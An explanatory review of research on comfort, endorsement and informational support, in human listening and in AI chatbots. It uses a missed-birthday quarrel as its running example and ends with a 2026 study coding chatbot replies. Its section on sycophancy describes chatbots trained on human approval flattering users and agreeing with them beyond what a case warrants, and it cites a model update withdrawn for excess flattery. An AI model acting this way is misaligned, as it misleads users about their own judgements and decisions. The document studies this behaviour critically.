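# Validation and informational support from AI advisers, and their effects on users' judgement

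## Understanding, endorsement and information: what the words mean

People ask chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about their quarrels, job offers, symptoms and debts. A chatbot can restate someone's situation correctly, tell them that their feelings make sense, agree with their conclusion, or supply facts they lacked, and its replies mix these kinds of help. Researchers in psychology, communication and machine learning have run experiments to find out whether people judge and decide better or worse afterwards. Their results conflict, partly because they use terms differently. Some use "validation" to mean acknowledging a feeling and others use it to mean agreeing with a conclusion, although a chatbot can acknowledge someone's anger without agreeing that anybody deserved it.

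### Four replies to one message

Suppose someone writes to a chatbot: "My sister missed my birthday last week. She didn't call or text. I drove four hours for hers in March. I'm going to block her number, and I won't come home at Christmas if she's there. Am I right?"

A reply that only comforts might read: "I'm so sorry. It hurts when someone that close lets the day go by, and it makes sense that you feel let down." This is emotional validation, which means telling someone that their feelings make sense given their situation. The reply doesn't address the phone number or Christmas.

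Endorsement is agreement with a person's account of events, moral verdict or planned action. The reply "Yes, you're right. She has shown you how little you matter to her. Block her" endorses all three. A chatbot can also endorse some and not others. It might agree that the sister behaved badly but advise against blocking her. Or it might agree with the plan, since some siblings do better with less contact, while doubting the person's belief that she doesn't care.

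A chatbot could also reply without addressing the user's feelings or giving a verdict: "If you block her number, you won't see an explanation or an apology if she sends one. Muting her is easier to undo. Your parents will need to know about Christmas well before December." This is informational support, meaning facts, advice or perspectives that help a person understand or solve a problem. It may be the most useful of the replies, but it may also seem cold to the user.

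Finally, the chatbot could show that it has grasped the situation and leave the verdict open: "You drove four hours for her in March, and last week she didn't send so much as a text, so it looks to you as though the effort only runs one way. Have I got that right? I can't tell from this whether cutting her off is the answer. It may depend on whether she has always been like this or whether something was going on last week." Accurate understanding is a correct grasp of a person's circumstances, feelings and reasons. It implies nothing about whether their conclusion is right: the restatement could be perfect and the plan a mistake. (For a chatbot, the term covers what the reply gets right about the person. Whether anything inside the machine resembles human empathy is a separate question.)

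Two other terms are esteem support, which affirms a person's worth or competence ("You've been a generous sibling"), and reframing, which offers another way to interpret the same events ("She may have lost track of the date in a bad week"). Real replies often combine several of these kinds of statement, so an experiment that compares a "supportive" chatbot with an "unsupportive" one may be varying comfort, agreement and information at once.

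### Where the distinction comes from

Therapists distinguished understanding from agreement decades before chatbots gave advice. In *Empathic*, a 1975 essay, the American psychologist Carl Rogers returned to a definition he had published in 1959. Being empathic means perceiving another person's frame of reference accurately, with its emotions and meanings, "as if one were the person", but without ever losing the "as if". A listener who loses it forgets that the hurt belongs to someone else, which Rogers calls identification. In the fuller 1975 description, the listener moves about in the other person's world "without making judgments", keeps checking with the speaker that the picture is accurate, and sets personal views and values aside "for the time being", which implies that the listener still holds them and can return to them.

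Rogers illustrates the checking with a man in a group who has been making vaguely negative remarks about his father. The facilitator suggests that he might be angry, and the man doesn't think so. The facilitator then tries "dissatisfied", and the man says perhaps. When the facilitator tries "disappointed", the man replies, "That's it!" and explains that he is disappointed that his father is not a strong person. The man is the authority on which word fits his feeling but not on his father's character, and the facilitator never agrees that the father is weak.

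Rogers and Farson (1957) had already applied the same idea to the workplace in *Active Listening*. In their example, a machinist tells his foreman that he has "finally finished with that damned lathe setup", and the foreman answers, "Had a pretty rough time of it?" The foreman shows that he heard, without promising an easier job next. Rogers and Farson observe that speakers constantly call on listeners to agree or disagree. They warn that a favourable judgement can block a speaker almost as much as a critical one, because someone who has just been told he is capable or right finds it harder to talk about his faults. After hearing "you're right", the writer with the sister would have less reason to mention ignoring two of her calls in May.

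Rogers and Farson were equally wary of advice and information, which they thought people seldom use and take as attempts to change them. Their view is not much of a guide to chatbots, because many people consult a chatbot to find something out. Experiments can test whether the information improves their decisions.

Marsha Linehan, the American psychologist who developed dialectical behaviour therapy (DBT), needed a finer scale. DBT began as a treatment for people at chronic risk of suicide, many with a diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, and it requires them to change a great deal. Linehan thought clients would not tolerate the pressure to change unless the therapist also showed them how their present reactions made sense. In a 1997 chapter she set out six levels of validation. The table below shows each level applied to the message about the birthday.

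| Level | What it asks of the therapist | A possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Listening | Pay attention, without deciding beforehand what the person means | "What happened on the day?" |
| 2. Accurate reflection | Restate the person's thoughts and feelings, and accept correction | "It seems to you that the effort only runs one way." |
| 3. The unspoken | Put into words, as a guess, what the person has not said | "Were you a little embarrassed to be waiting for the phone?" |
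| 4. Past causes | Show how history or biology explains the reaction, even if it does not fit the present facts | "If people have dropped you before, a silent birthday would feel like the start of it." |
| 5. Present circumstances | Show how the reaction is reasonable given what is happening now | "Most people would be hurt by silence after making that drive." |
| 6. Radical genuineness | Treat the person as an equal who can take an honest response | "I think you might regret blocking her, and I'd rather tell you so." |

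Linehan's condition is that the therapist should validate only what is valid. The same act can be valid in one respect and invalid in another. Blocking the number makes sense as a way to stop checking the phone tonight, but not as a way to get more attention from the sister, if that is what the writer wants. A therapist who approves of the act without drawing that distinction tells the client that a self-defeating pattern is fine and makes it harder to work on. Palo Alto University's guidance on DBT describes a "fine line" for clinicians, who should not invalidate clients who own up to harmful behaviour but should not reinforce the behaviour either.

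Endorsement is most likely at level five, because whether a reaction is reasonable now depends on what the sister did and why, and the therapist has heard only one side. Level four carries less of this risk because it explains the reaction by the client's past and makes no claim about the sister. A chatbot with a single message to go on usually knows little of that past, so it is left with reflection, tentative guesses and questions.

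Suicide is the hardest clinical case, because agreeing with the person's conclusion could be fatal and dismissing the feeling may end the conversation. *Exploring Counselor Practices and Risk Assessment in a Proactive Digital Intervention* (Peart, Hetrick and colleagues, 2023) analysed 35 text conversations from a New Zealand service whose counsellors contacted people aged 13 to 25 after they had posted signs of distress on Instagram. The counsellors validated the experiences that had led a young person to feel suicidal, but not the act of suicide. One said that wanting to "disappear" was "a really understandable response" to daily pain. Another wrote that a young person must have been in a very dark place "to have felt like suicide was the only way out", where "felt like" attributes the conclusion to the person's state at the time without confirming it. The counsellors then asked directly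 about intent, plans and safety, and in almost every conversation they went on to look for help the young person would accept.

So trained people can separate the two in writing, even under pressure. It is less clear how well this worked, because Peart and colleagues studied what the counsellors wrote and did not examine how the young people experienced it. Their sample also includes only those who came back for a later feedback conversation.

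Communication researchers reached a division similar to Linehan's by sorting what ordinary helpers do. Cutrona and Suhr built a coding scheme of 23 supportive behaviours in five groups: informational, emotional and esteem support, network support (a sense of belonging) and tangible help. Price, Surr and colleagues (2025), in *The Provision of Social Support in an Online Support Forum for Caregivers*, adapted it to classify 893 posts by people looking after someone with both dementia and cancer. They counted 615 instances of informational support, 503 of emotional support and 99 of esteem support. They put "understanding and empathy" under emotional support and "validation" under esteem support. They define validation as agreement with the recipient's perspective, or endorsement, which is the meaning Linehan warned against. Helping someone "reassess or redefine" their situation, which is close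 to reframing, counts as informational support.

Researchers don't all divide the categories the same way. Burleson (2003) points out that esteem support can count as a form of emotional support, since much distress starts with a blow to the self, such as a rejection or a failure. The National Cancer Institute's *Social Support* page describes the optimal matching hypothesis, which holds that support helps only to the extent that its type fits the demands of the problem. Cutrona and Suhr found limited evidence for this. Of the five types, information was the only one that people valued differently depending on how much control anyone had over the problem.

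### Why the line is hard to draw

Bergen, Bortolotti and colleagues (2022), in *Communication in youth mental health clinical encounters*, define validation as understanding and accepting another person's internal experience, "distinct from agreement or approval". They studied recordings of 19 assessments of young people who had come to English emergency departments with self-harm or suicidal thoughts. In one, a young person in tears wants to be sedated and to wake up with it all gone, and the practitioner replies, "Unfortunately that doesn't happen does it." The answer is true, but the young person sobs and has to take a break. In another, a young person describes deaths in a car crash. The practitioner answers, "Of course. It's a really horrendous event to have happened", and the young person then discloses a further fear.

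The second answer is good comfort, but it also contains a judgement that the event was horrendous. Nobody will dispute that about a fatal crash. In the birthday case, the same kind of reply ("Of course. That's a horrible way to treat someone") would be a judgement of a person who isn't there to answer. Techniques that are safe with grief and illness can turn into endorsement when the trouble is a quarrel.

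In *Defining pain-validation*, a paper on chronic pain, Nicola, Correia and colleagues (2022) start from a broad sense of validation, in which validating feelings or behaviour means sanctioning a person's "thoughts or actions" as worthy of acceptance and support. They also hold, however, that a doctor can validate a patient's pain whatever the doctor decides about medication or fitness for work. This works for pain because their definition requires the doctor to believe that the pain is real for the patient, and no one else has direct access to it. But a quarrel has at least two witnesses, so believing the writer's whole account already means deciding something about the sister.

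Anger is harder to validate than sadness because it usually involves an accusation. "Your sadness makes sense" implies only that the writer has lost something. "Your anger makes sense" can be a remark about the writer, meaning that anyone who believed the same things would be angry, or about the sister, meaning that what she did justifies the anger. Someone who has just asked "Am I right?" could easily take it the second way.

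Some people want endorsement. *Characteristics and 10 key components of interpersonal caring*, a narrative review, describes comforting as taking the other person's side and becoming "an unconditional ally" instead of defending whoever caused the hurt. It gives the example of a helper who "does not make excuses for others". By that standard, a chatbot stops comforting a user hurt by their sister when it suggests she may have had a bad week. The review is about caring for people with serious mental illness, who may have had few allies, and its advice may be sound there. It does show that comforting someone without endorsing their view can have a drawback, because a person who wanted an ally will notice that they didn't get one.

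A chatbot that gives no verdict may still seem to endorse the plan. The writer asked a yes-or-no question and announced a plan, so if the chatbot replies with sympathy and never mentions the plan, the writer may take its silence as agreement. Practical help can have the same effect. A chatbot that explains how to block a number, or drafts the message to the parents, treats the decision as settled even if it never says it agrees. This is why the reply that leaves the verdict open does so explicitly and gives a reason.

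### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users more than the case warrants. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. One source of the tendency is training on human approval. People compare pairs of replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. A second model learns from these choices to score replies, and developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In the usual formula, the odds that people prefer one reply to another depend on the difference between their scores, so if 60 readers in 100 prefer the endorsing reply to the birthday message, it scores slightly higher. A chatbot trained hard towards high scores may then endorse far more often than 60 times in 100. The readers also choose on the spot, without seeing how things turn out for the user. *Towards Understanding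 Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that, in a set of such choices, agreement with the user's stated views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become too flattering. The company later partly blamed an added training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Approval training is probably not the whole explanation, since models trained without it also tend to echo users' stated views.

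### What counts as better judgement

A researcher needs a standard to judge whether a chatbot agreed more than was warranted, or whether its advice left someone worse off. The easiest standard is accuracy. Researchers can give people a problem with a known answer, let some of them consult a chatbot, and count how many in each group get it right.

Endorsement is especially likely to affect confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Calibration is how well a person's confidence matches how often they are right. For example, someone might answer 60% of questions correctly and feel 60% sure on average. If, after a week with an agreeable chatbot, they still answer 60% correctly but feel 80% sure, they will take bets they ought to refuse. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better.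 If this person states the same confidence on every question, their score worsens from 0.24 to 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by saying "50%" every time.

Researchers cannot check people's judgements about a quarrel against a known correct answer, so they often ask participants how willing they are to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising, getting in touch or changing their own behaviour. People do not always act on these stated intentions. Repair is not always wise either, since someone with a violent brother may do well to stay away. The measure is most informative when outsiders have independently judged that the participant was at least partly in the wrong.

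Researchers can also ask people how they are doing weeks after getting advice. This captures consequences that nobody foresaw when the advice was given. But it also captures luck and everything else that happened in those weeks, so a single piece of advice has to be very good or very bad to have a detectable effect. A few weeks can also be too short, since a person can feel better for having cut off a sister whom they will miss in ten years.

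Whichever measure is used, the result depends on the comparison condition, which may be no chatbot, a neutral one, or one that disagrees. Suppose that people who talked to an agreeing chatbot rate their willingness to apologise at 3 out of 7, and people who talked to a disagreeing one rate it at 5. If people who talked to no chatbot also rate it at 3, the disagreeing chatbot raised willingness and the agreeing one had no effect. If they rate it at 5, the agreeing chatbot lowered it. Without the no-chatbot group, researchers can't tell which chatbot caused the difference.

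Some choices can't be judged by any of these measures. Whether to leave a secure job for a riskier one that pays more, or how much rudeness to put up with from a sister, depends partly on what a person likes and what they think they owe to others. Two people could know every relevant fact, choose differently, and both choose well. For choices like these, researchers can record which option each person favours before receiving advice (their initial leaning) and which they favour afterwards. Advice may bring people with opposite leanings closer together (convergence) or move them further apart (divergence). A chatbot that endorses whatever it hears should produce divergence, as the person inclined to block the sister and the person inclined to forgive her each grow surer. Neither pattern is good or bad in itself. If the two disagreed because one of them didn't know that the sister had been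 in hospital, a useful fact would produce convergence. But if one puts family first and the other puts peace and quiet first, convergence may only mean that the chatbot has talked one of them out of their own values.

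## What comfort and reinterpretation do between people

Research on people talking to people is the source of both the hope that an understanding chatbot will help its users think and the fear that it will soothe them without changing their thinking. In a typical experiment, researchers train one person to respond in a set way and then measure how the other feels or thinks. They measure mood, closeness and opinions far more often than accuracy, so the results are only indirect evidence on whether comfort improves judgement.

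### Telling people that their feelings make sense

Psychologists usually test emotional validation against invalidation, which means telling people that their reaction is wrong or makes no sense. Shenk and Fruzzetti (2011) gave undergraduates stressful maths problems and commented on their feelings as they worked. Students who heard invalidating comments grew more upset, and their heart rates rose. Students who heard validating comments had no significant change in mood, and their heart rates fell. Vangronsveld and Linton (2011) interviewed nurses with back pain. The nurses became less frustrated and angry when the interviewer validated them, and more so when the interviewer did not.

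Comparing validation only with invalidation can't show whether validation helped or invalidation hurt. Greville-Harris and colleagues (2016) added a neutral response, and people who received validation did no better than those who received the neutral response. Only the invalidated group stood out, with a higher heart rate. Much of the benefit credited to validation may therefore come from not being invalidated.

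In *The who and what of validation*, Kuo, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) asked whether the effect of validation depends on the emotion and on how well a person regulates emotions. They had 126 students in Toronto listen to two recorded stories and imagine themselves in each. In one, a mother rejects the listener over poor exam marks, and in the other, the listener blunders through a job interview. After each story, the students rated twelve emotions, and a computer picked out the strongest and told them that either 90% or only 10% of others had reported the same emotion. Throughout, the students turned a dial to show how they felt, from 0 (very negative) to 9 (very positive).

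Students who had more trouble regulating their emotions improved more after the validating message if their main feeling was shame or sadness, and less if it was fear. Kuo and colleagues suggest that someone who is ashamed takes comfort in knowing that others feel the same, while someone who is afraid may take the message as confirmation that the threat is real. But the invalidating message improved the students' average mood from 4.34 to 5.46, which the researchers had not predicted, while the validating message barely changed it (4.07 to 4.21). One possible reason is that the invalidating message's claim that "only 10% felt ashamed" also implies that there was little to be ashamed of, which would make it a kind of reframing.

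This is a weak test of validation. The message lasted ten seconds and came from a computer, there was no neutral message for comparison, and the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they ran. They had predicted that validating anger would intensify it, which matters a good deal for advice about quarrels. But only eight students named anger or disgust as their strongest feeling before the validating message, so the prediction remains untested.

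### Comforting compared with reframing

People talk to someone about most of their emotional experiences. In earlier experiments by the Belgian psychologist Bernard Rimé and others, talking about an upsetting event did not reduce its emotional impact, although many people believe that it does, and those who had talked said that it had helped.

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, tested what kind of listener makes a difference. Eighty-nine psychology students each brought a close friend, partner or sibling. The guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to animals and Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes. Nils and Rimé had told some students to be warm and sympathetic and others to stay detached. Within each group, they told half to offer a more hopeful view of the film and half to give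 no opinion. Two days later the guests watched the film again. The table gives their average scores.

| Listener's instructions | Upset after talking (1–10) | Upset two days later (1–10) | Closeness after talking (1–7) | Benefit reported two days later (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort and reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Comfort only | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Reframing only | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
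| Neither | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reframing made the film less upsetting, immediately and two days later. It also left people with a better opinion of human nature, which comfort did not change. Comfort made people feel closer to the listener and less lonely, but at first it also left them more upset than a detached listener did. Both effects had faded two days later. Even so, people who had received comfort tended to say the conversation had done them more good, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. This rating included questions about whether the conversation had reduced their negative feelings and given them a different perspective, although comfort had done neither by the study's other measures.

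Nils and Rimé's experiment can't support their conclusion that putting an emotion into words makes it worse, because all four groups talked. An earlier study by Lepore and colleagues (2004) included people who didn't talk at all after an upsetting film. Only people who talked to a listener who challenged their view of the film coped better than this group when they saw it again. Talking to a supportive listener, or alone, made no clear difference.

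The "reframing" in Nils and Rimé's experiment also combined informational support with emotional validation. The students passed on facts, for instance that the cattle markets in the film had since closed and that courts had tried some of the Nazis responsible. But Nils and Rimé also instructed the students, even those who were supposed to stay detached, to insist that the guest's feelings were "completely normal and legitimate". So the listeners who did most good may have acknowledged the feeling briefly and then added something new. The comforting listeners were not allowed to give opinions, so the experiment doesn't show what effect endorsement has.

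A film about strangers is also easier to reinterpret than one's own divorce. Nils and Rimé suggest that people are not open to a new perspective soon after something bad happens to them, and that a listener should comfort first and reframe later. This is plausible, but they didn't vary the timing.

Comfort may have a different effect when it goes on for months. In 2002 the American psychologist Amanda Rose described co-rumination, in which friends repeatedly go over the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on how bad they feel. She surveyed 608 American schoolchildren aged about eight to fifteen, and those who co-ruminated more had closer friendships but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. A single survey can't show whether the talking caused the distress or unhappy children talked more, so Rose, Carlson and Waller (2007) followed 813 pupils for six months. Among girls,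 co-rumination predicted both closer friendships and more symptoms later on, and girls with more symptoms also went on to co-ruminate more. Among boys, it predicted only closer friendships. Nobody assigned the children to co-ruminate, so something else in their lives may explain part of the pattern. Still, a chatbot doesn't get tired or change the subject as a friend eventually does.

### Whether good listening helps people think

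Carl Rogers thought that an understanding listener could do more than comfort people, because those who feel safe with a listener stop defending their views and start to examine them. Guy Itzchakov, a psychologist at the University of Haifa, has tested this idea in a series of experiments on disagreement. *Listening to understand* (Itzchakov, Weinstein and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 310 people watched a video and imagined being the speaker, followed by three experiments using live video calls.

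In the calls, Israeli students spent ten minutes explaining their opinion on a public question to a listener, knowing that the listener held the opposite view. None of the listeners argued. Half kept eye contact, showed interest and summarised what they had heard ("I want to make sure I understand"). The others gave little response and seemed distracted at least once.

Two of the experiments measured how extreme people's opinions were by their distance from the midpoint of a nine-point scale, which gives a score from 0 to 4. After students talked with a good listener about COVID-19 vaccination certificates, their opinions were 0.37 points less extreme. When the topic was a universal basic income, the drop was 0.31 points. Opinions did not change significantly after a conversation with a poorer listener. People who had a good listener also reported thinking more deeply about the topic. They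 did not switch sides, and in the basic-income experiment those who had opposed the policy at the start hardly moved.

The second result repeats the first on a new topic, with a listener who posed as a fellow participant, so students had less reason to please the researchers. The effect is still small and comes from the same research group. The comparison condition was a rather inattentive listener, so the experiments don't show how good listening compares with an ordinary conversation or with someone who endorses the speaker's view. A more moderate opinion is also not always a better one, since someone who is strongly and correctly convinced that a relative is stealing from them gains nothing by becoming less sure.

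A much larger field experiment gives reason for caution about what listening can add. In *Listen for a change*, Santoro and colleagues (2025) had professional canvassers hold video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration. They randomly varied whether the canvasser told a story about an undocumented immigrant and, separately, whether the canvasser practised good, non-judgemental listening. The story reduced prejudice and changed opinions on policy for at least five weeks. Listening improved people's impression of the canvasser and made them think harder about the topic, but it did not increase the story's effect on their prejudice or policy opinions.

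The two findings can both be true, because Itzchakov's listeners offered no arguments and Santoro's canvassers did. But Santoro's field experiment counts against a popular theory of advice, that people must feel understood before they will take in anything new. Nils and Rimé's study also counts against it, because reframing worked about equally well with and without warmth.

### When disagreement passes for bad listening

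People may think that a listener who disagrees with them has listened badly, even if the listener understood them perfectly. Ren and Schaumberg (2024) ran 11 studies with 3,396 adults for *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*. *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024) describes the first study, in which students gave their views on campus life in a video meeting. The listener was an actor who made eye contact, nodded and said things like "makes sense". Afterwards the students saw a form that the listener had supposedly filled in, which always said that the listener had understood them and found them thoughtful. In one version the form also said that the listener strongly agreed with them, and in the other that the listener strongly disagreed.

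The conversations themselves did not differ between the groups, but students who read that the listener disagreed rated the listening lower. In another study, people recorded their thoughts on a social or political topic and received feedback from a supposed reviewer. They rated reviewers who agreed but had clearly not paid attention as better listeners than reviewers who had paid attention but disagreed. Ren and Schaumberg's explanation is that people think their own views are plainly correct, so they assume anyone who listened properly would agree.

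If this holds for chatbots, training on human approval may reward agreement even when the people choosing between replies mean to reward understanding.

*Listening Across the Divide* (Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues, 2026) reports the same bias in one study but not in another. The researchers first asked 492 people to recall a conversation with a colleague. Those who recalled an agreement rated the colleague's listening 1.26 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who recalled a disagreement. The researchers then ran live conversations with 205 students about whether companies should be able to hire students around their class schedules. Listeners who gave little response got about the same ratings whether they agreed or disagreed, though the margin of error doesn't rule out a penalty for disagreeing of up to about a third of a point.

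The live conversations may have been too mild to produce the bias, since the listener disagreed only briefly and on a topic that rarely causes arguments. Ren and Schaumberg's participants learned of the disagreement at the end, when they may have been looking for a verdict. Recalled conversations are harder to interpret, because a colleague who disagreed may really have listened less well. So the penalty for disagreeing probably varies with the circumstances, and it may be larger when people have asked directly whether they are right.

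Good listening can also make up for disagreement. In the live conversations, students felt better after talking to an attentive listener who disagreed than after talking to a less attentive one who agreed. The recalled conversations showed the same pattern, although people felt best when a colleague had both listened well and agreed. An understanding adviser who disagrees can therefore comfort people as well as a careless one who endorses everything, but perhaps not as well as one who both understands and agrees.

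### Disagreeing in receptive words

In one of Ren and Schaumberg's studies, speakers did give credit to listeners who disagreed with them. These listeners expressed respect for the speaker's view and interest in it, and explained in general terms why they disagreed. But the speakers took this to mean that the listeners partly agreed.

In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) define receptiveness as language that shows a willingness to engage thoughtfully with opposing views. They trained an algorithm to recognise it and applied the algorithm to policy discussions between government executives. Colleagues preferred the executives with higher scores as teammates and advisers. The executives' discussion partners also noticed the difference, but the executives' ratings of themselves did not predict it, so someone who means to be open-minded may not sound that way.

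Yeomans and colleagues found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts drew fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Such editors may differ in other ways too, so an experiment by the same researchers gives stronger evidence. They gave writers a "receptiveness recipe", and readers who disagreed with these writers found them more attractive as future collaborators and their messages more persuasive.

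*Four steps to help people feel listened to* (Minson, 2023) explains the method for a general audience. It advises writers to hedge their claims, point out where they agree, acknowledge the other person's view, and say what they are for instead of what they are against. A receptive reply to the person whose sister forgot their birthday might read: "You drove four hours in March and then heard nothing, and I can see why you want to stop putting in the effort. I agree that something has to change. I might be missing part of the story, but I think muting her would be better for you than blocking her."

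This reply shows understanding and still disagrees with the plan. But the approach includes expressing some agreement, so part of its success may come from agreement, which it is meant to work without. Hedging also makes the advice easier to miss, since a reader who wants permission to block the sister could stop at "I agree that something has to change". An experiment on receptive advice should therefore check whether people can say afterwards what the adviser recommended, as well as whether they liked the wording.

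### Comfort without information, and information without comfort

These experiments can't establish whether people respond to a chatbot's attention roughly as they do to a person's. If they do, an adviser that comforts users without adding or endorsing anything should leave them feeling closer to it and convinced that it helped. They should still be about as upset the next time the sister's name comes up, and their view of her should be much the same. Co-rumination research suggests that some of them will feel worse if they return every evening to go over the birthday again.

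An adviser that informs without showing understanding should do better than people would expect from its cold manner. In Nils and Rimé's experiment, the people who were least upset after two days had talked to a detached friend who offered a new perspective, but they were not reliably better off than those whose friend offered both a new perspective and warmth. Santoro's canvassers changed minds with a story whether or not they listened well.

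The people in these experiments had agreed to sit through a conversation, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer can close the window or ask another chatbot. In Itzchakov's basic-income experiment, students with a good listener rated their wish to talk to that person again at 7.46 out of 9, compared with 5.39 for students with a poorer listener. Showing understanding may therefore matter most for whether people stay long enough to hear the information and whether they come back. They may also come back to an adviser that only comforts them, since people in Nils and Rimé's experiment tended to credit comfort with benefits it had not brought.

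## Can a chatbot comfort without endorsing? Nine thousand replies measured

If comfort keeps people coming back to an adviser, it matters whether a chatbot can comfort them without telling them they are right. Researchers can check this without recruiting users, by coding each of a chatbot's replies for comfort and agreement. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) did this with about 9,000 replies from GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model.

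Chi and colleagues took 2,991 posts from four Reddit forums, two where people vent and two where people ask for advice, and had the model answer each post three times: once with no special instruction, once after being told it was a close friend of the writer, and once after being told it was the writer's licensed therapist. Two other AI models, Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the replies. The analysis covers the 8,930 replies for which both gave usable ratings.

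### Nine behaviours in three groups

The two AI judges looked for nine behaviours, which Chi and colleagues drew from psychological theory with the help of a clinical psychologist. For each behaviour, a judge decided whether it was present and, if so, rated its strength from 1 to 4. The examples below apply the definitions to the message about the missed birthday.

| Group | Behaviour | What the judges looked for | Example | Loading |
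|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | Emotional validation | Treating feelings as understandable | "It makes sense that you feel hurt." | 0.76 |
| Soothe | Containment | Calming the person down | "You don't have to settle Christmas tonight." | 0.84 |
| Soothe | Esteem support | Affirming worth, character or effort | "That drive was a generous thing to do." | 0.74 |
| Reframe | Reappraisal | Offering or inviting another explanation | "Could she have lost track of the date?" | 0.77 |
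| Reframe | Psychoeducation | Giving general psychological knowledge or naming a pattern | "Slights feel bigger when we're worn out." | 0.89 |
| Reframe | Moral discordance | Contradicting the person's view of who is to blame | "One missed birthday doesn't make her a bad sister." | 0.49 |
| Endorse | Appraisal endorsement | Stating someone's motives, or the outcome, as fact | "She ignored you on purpose." | 0.82 |
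| Endorse | Moral concordance | Agreeing with the person's view of who is to blame | "She was wrong to do that." | 0.82 |
| Endorse | Amplification | Raising the emotional pitch above the person's own | "What a cruel, heartless thing to do to you!" | 0.60 |

Chi and colleagues sorted the behaviours with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds ratings that tend to rise and fall together. They named the three resulting groups Soothe, Reframe and Endorse. The loading in the last column shows how strongly a behaviour belongs to its group, and values near 1 are the strongest.

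The Endorse measure is narrower than endorsement as defined earlier, because none of the three behaviours it counts is agreeing with a planned action. A chatbot that replied "Good idea, block her" would score zero on Endorse unless it also blamed the sister or claimed to know her motives. The results therefore leave out the kind of agreement that may most influence what people do next.

Moral discordance fits its group least well. It also loads 0.35 on Soothe, probably because many people who write such posts blame themselves. Telling them "You did nothing wrong" contradicts their verdict but also comforts them. A high Reframe score therefore doesn't always mean that the chatbot challenged the user in a way they would dislike.

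### What a correlation of .04 means

The correlation between Soothe and Endorse was .04, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. How comforting a reply is therefore barely predicts how much it endorses. If the model could comfort people only by agreeing with them, the correlation would be far higher.

The figure does not show some small differences within the Soothe group. Emotional validation loads at 0.21 on Endorse and containment at −0.21. Replies that acknowledged feelings endorsed slightly more than average, replies that calmed people down endorsed slightly less, and the two roughly cancel out. Chi and colleagues also built some of the separation into their method by telling the judges to score each behaviour independently and defining emotional validation as neutral about the facts.

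Comfort was much more common than endorsement. Each soothing behaviour appeared in 80–93% of replies, and each endorsing behaviour in 19–40%. Both ranges may be too high because of what the judges were told to count. "You're probably overreacting a bit" counted as the weakest grade of emotional validation, although most people would call it invalidating. Simply restating the user's view, and clearly attributing it to the user, counted as the weakest grade of appraisal endorsement.

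### The same model as friend and therapist

The comparison between personas is better evidence than the correlation because the model answered the same posts each time and only the instruction changed. The table shows how much each persona changed the average score, compared with replies written without a persona, in standard deviations (a measure of how much scores typically vary between replies).

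| Persona | Soothe | Reframe | Endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

A two-sentence instruction to act as a therapist made the model comfort people more than it did by default and endorse their views less, so it can comfort without endorsing. When told to act as a friend, it did more of both.

These shifts are modest. The friend replies contained appraisal endorsement 13 percentage points more often than the therapist replies, and moral concordance 7 points more often. Amplification did not differ reliably, so the friend replies showed more agreement but not more anger on the person's behalf. Length does not explain the gap in endorsement, which widened from about 0.31 to 0.43 standard deviations when Chi and colleagues adjusted for length. The gap in comfort was no longer reliable after that adjustment.

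Comfort and endorsement can still rise together. People who vented received 0.58 standard deviations more comfort and 0.31 more endorsement than people who asked for advice. The posts differed in other ways, but most of the difference in endorsement (0.23) remained after Chi and colleagues adjusted for length, topic, negative emotion and conflict. The gap between chatbots set up as friends and those set up as therapists was also wider for venting. Someone who complains about their sister to a chatbot set up as a friend is therefore likely to get more endorsement than someone who asks one set up as a therapist what to do.

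Chi and colleagues measured how much the model agreed, without judging whether it should have. Some of the writers had surely been mistreated, and a friend would be right to tell them so. Since both personas answered the same posts, they can't both have agreed exactly as much as the facts warranted, but the data don't show which was closer.

### What human readers noticed

To check the AI judges, Chi and colleagues asked two clinically trained people from a university counselling programme to code 60 of the replies without knowing which persona had produced them. They measured the two experts' agreement with weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Agreement was .80 on Soothe and .69 on Reframe, but only .40 on Endorse. With so few replies, the true figure for Endorse could be anywhere from .04 to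 .64.

Each AI judge agreed fairly well with the average of the two experts on Endorse (.63 and .65). This is reassuring, although averaging two people's ratings removes some of their individual quirks and so makes agreement easier. The low agreement between the experts is understandable, since "That must have been so unfair" could express sympathy or a judgement that the user was treated unfairly.

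Chi and colleagues showed replies to 94 American adults without clinical training. Each person read one post with its three replies and looked for the same nine behaviours. By majority vote, they caught 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had marked, or 60%. When both experts agreed that a behaviour in the Endorse group was absent, the lay readers agreed 86% of the time, so they were more likely to miss endorsement than to imagine it. They caught 67% of instances of reframing, but with only 30 instances of endorsement, the difference could easily be chance. More strikingly, individual readers agreed little with each other about endorsement, with a reliability of .08 on a scale up to 1, compared with .29 for Soothe and .27 for Reframe.

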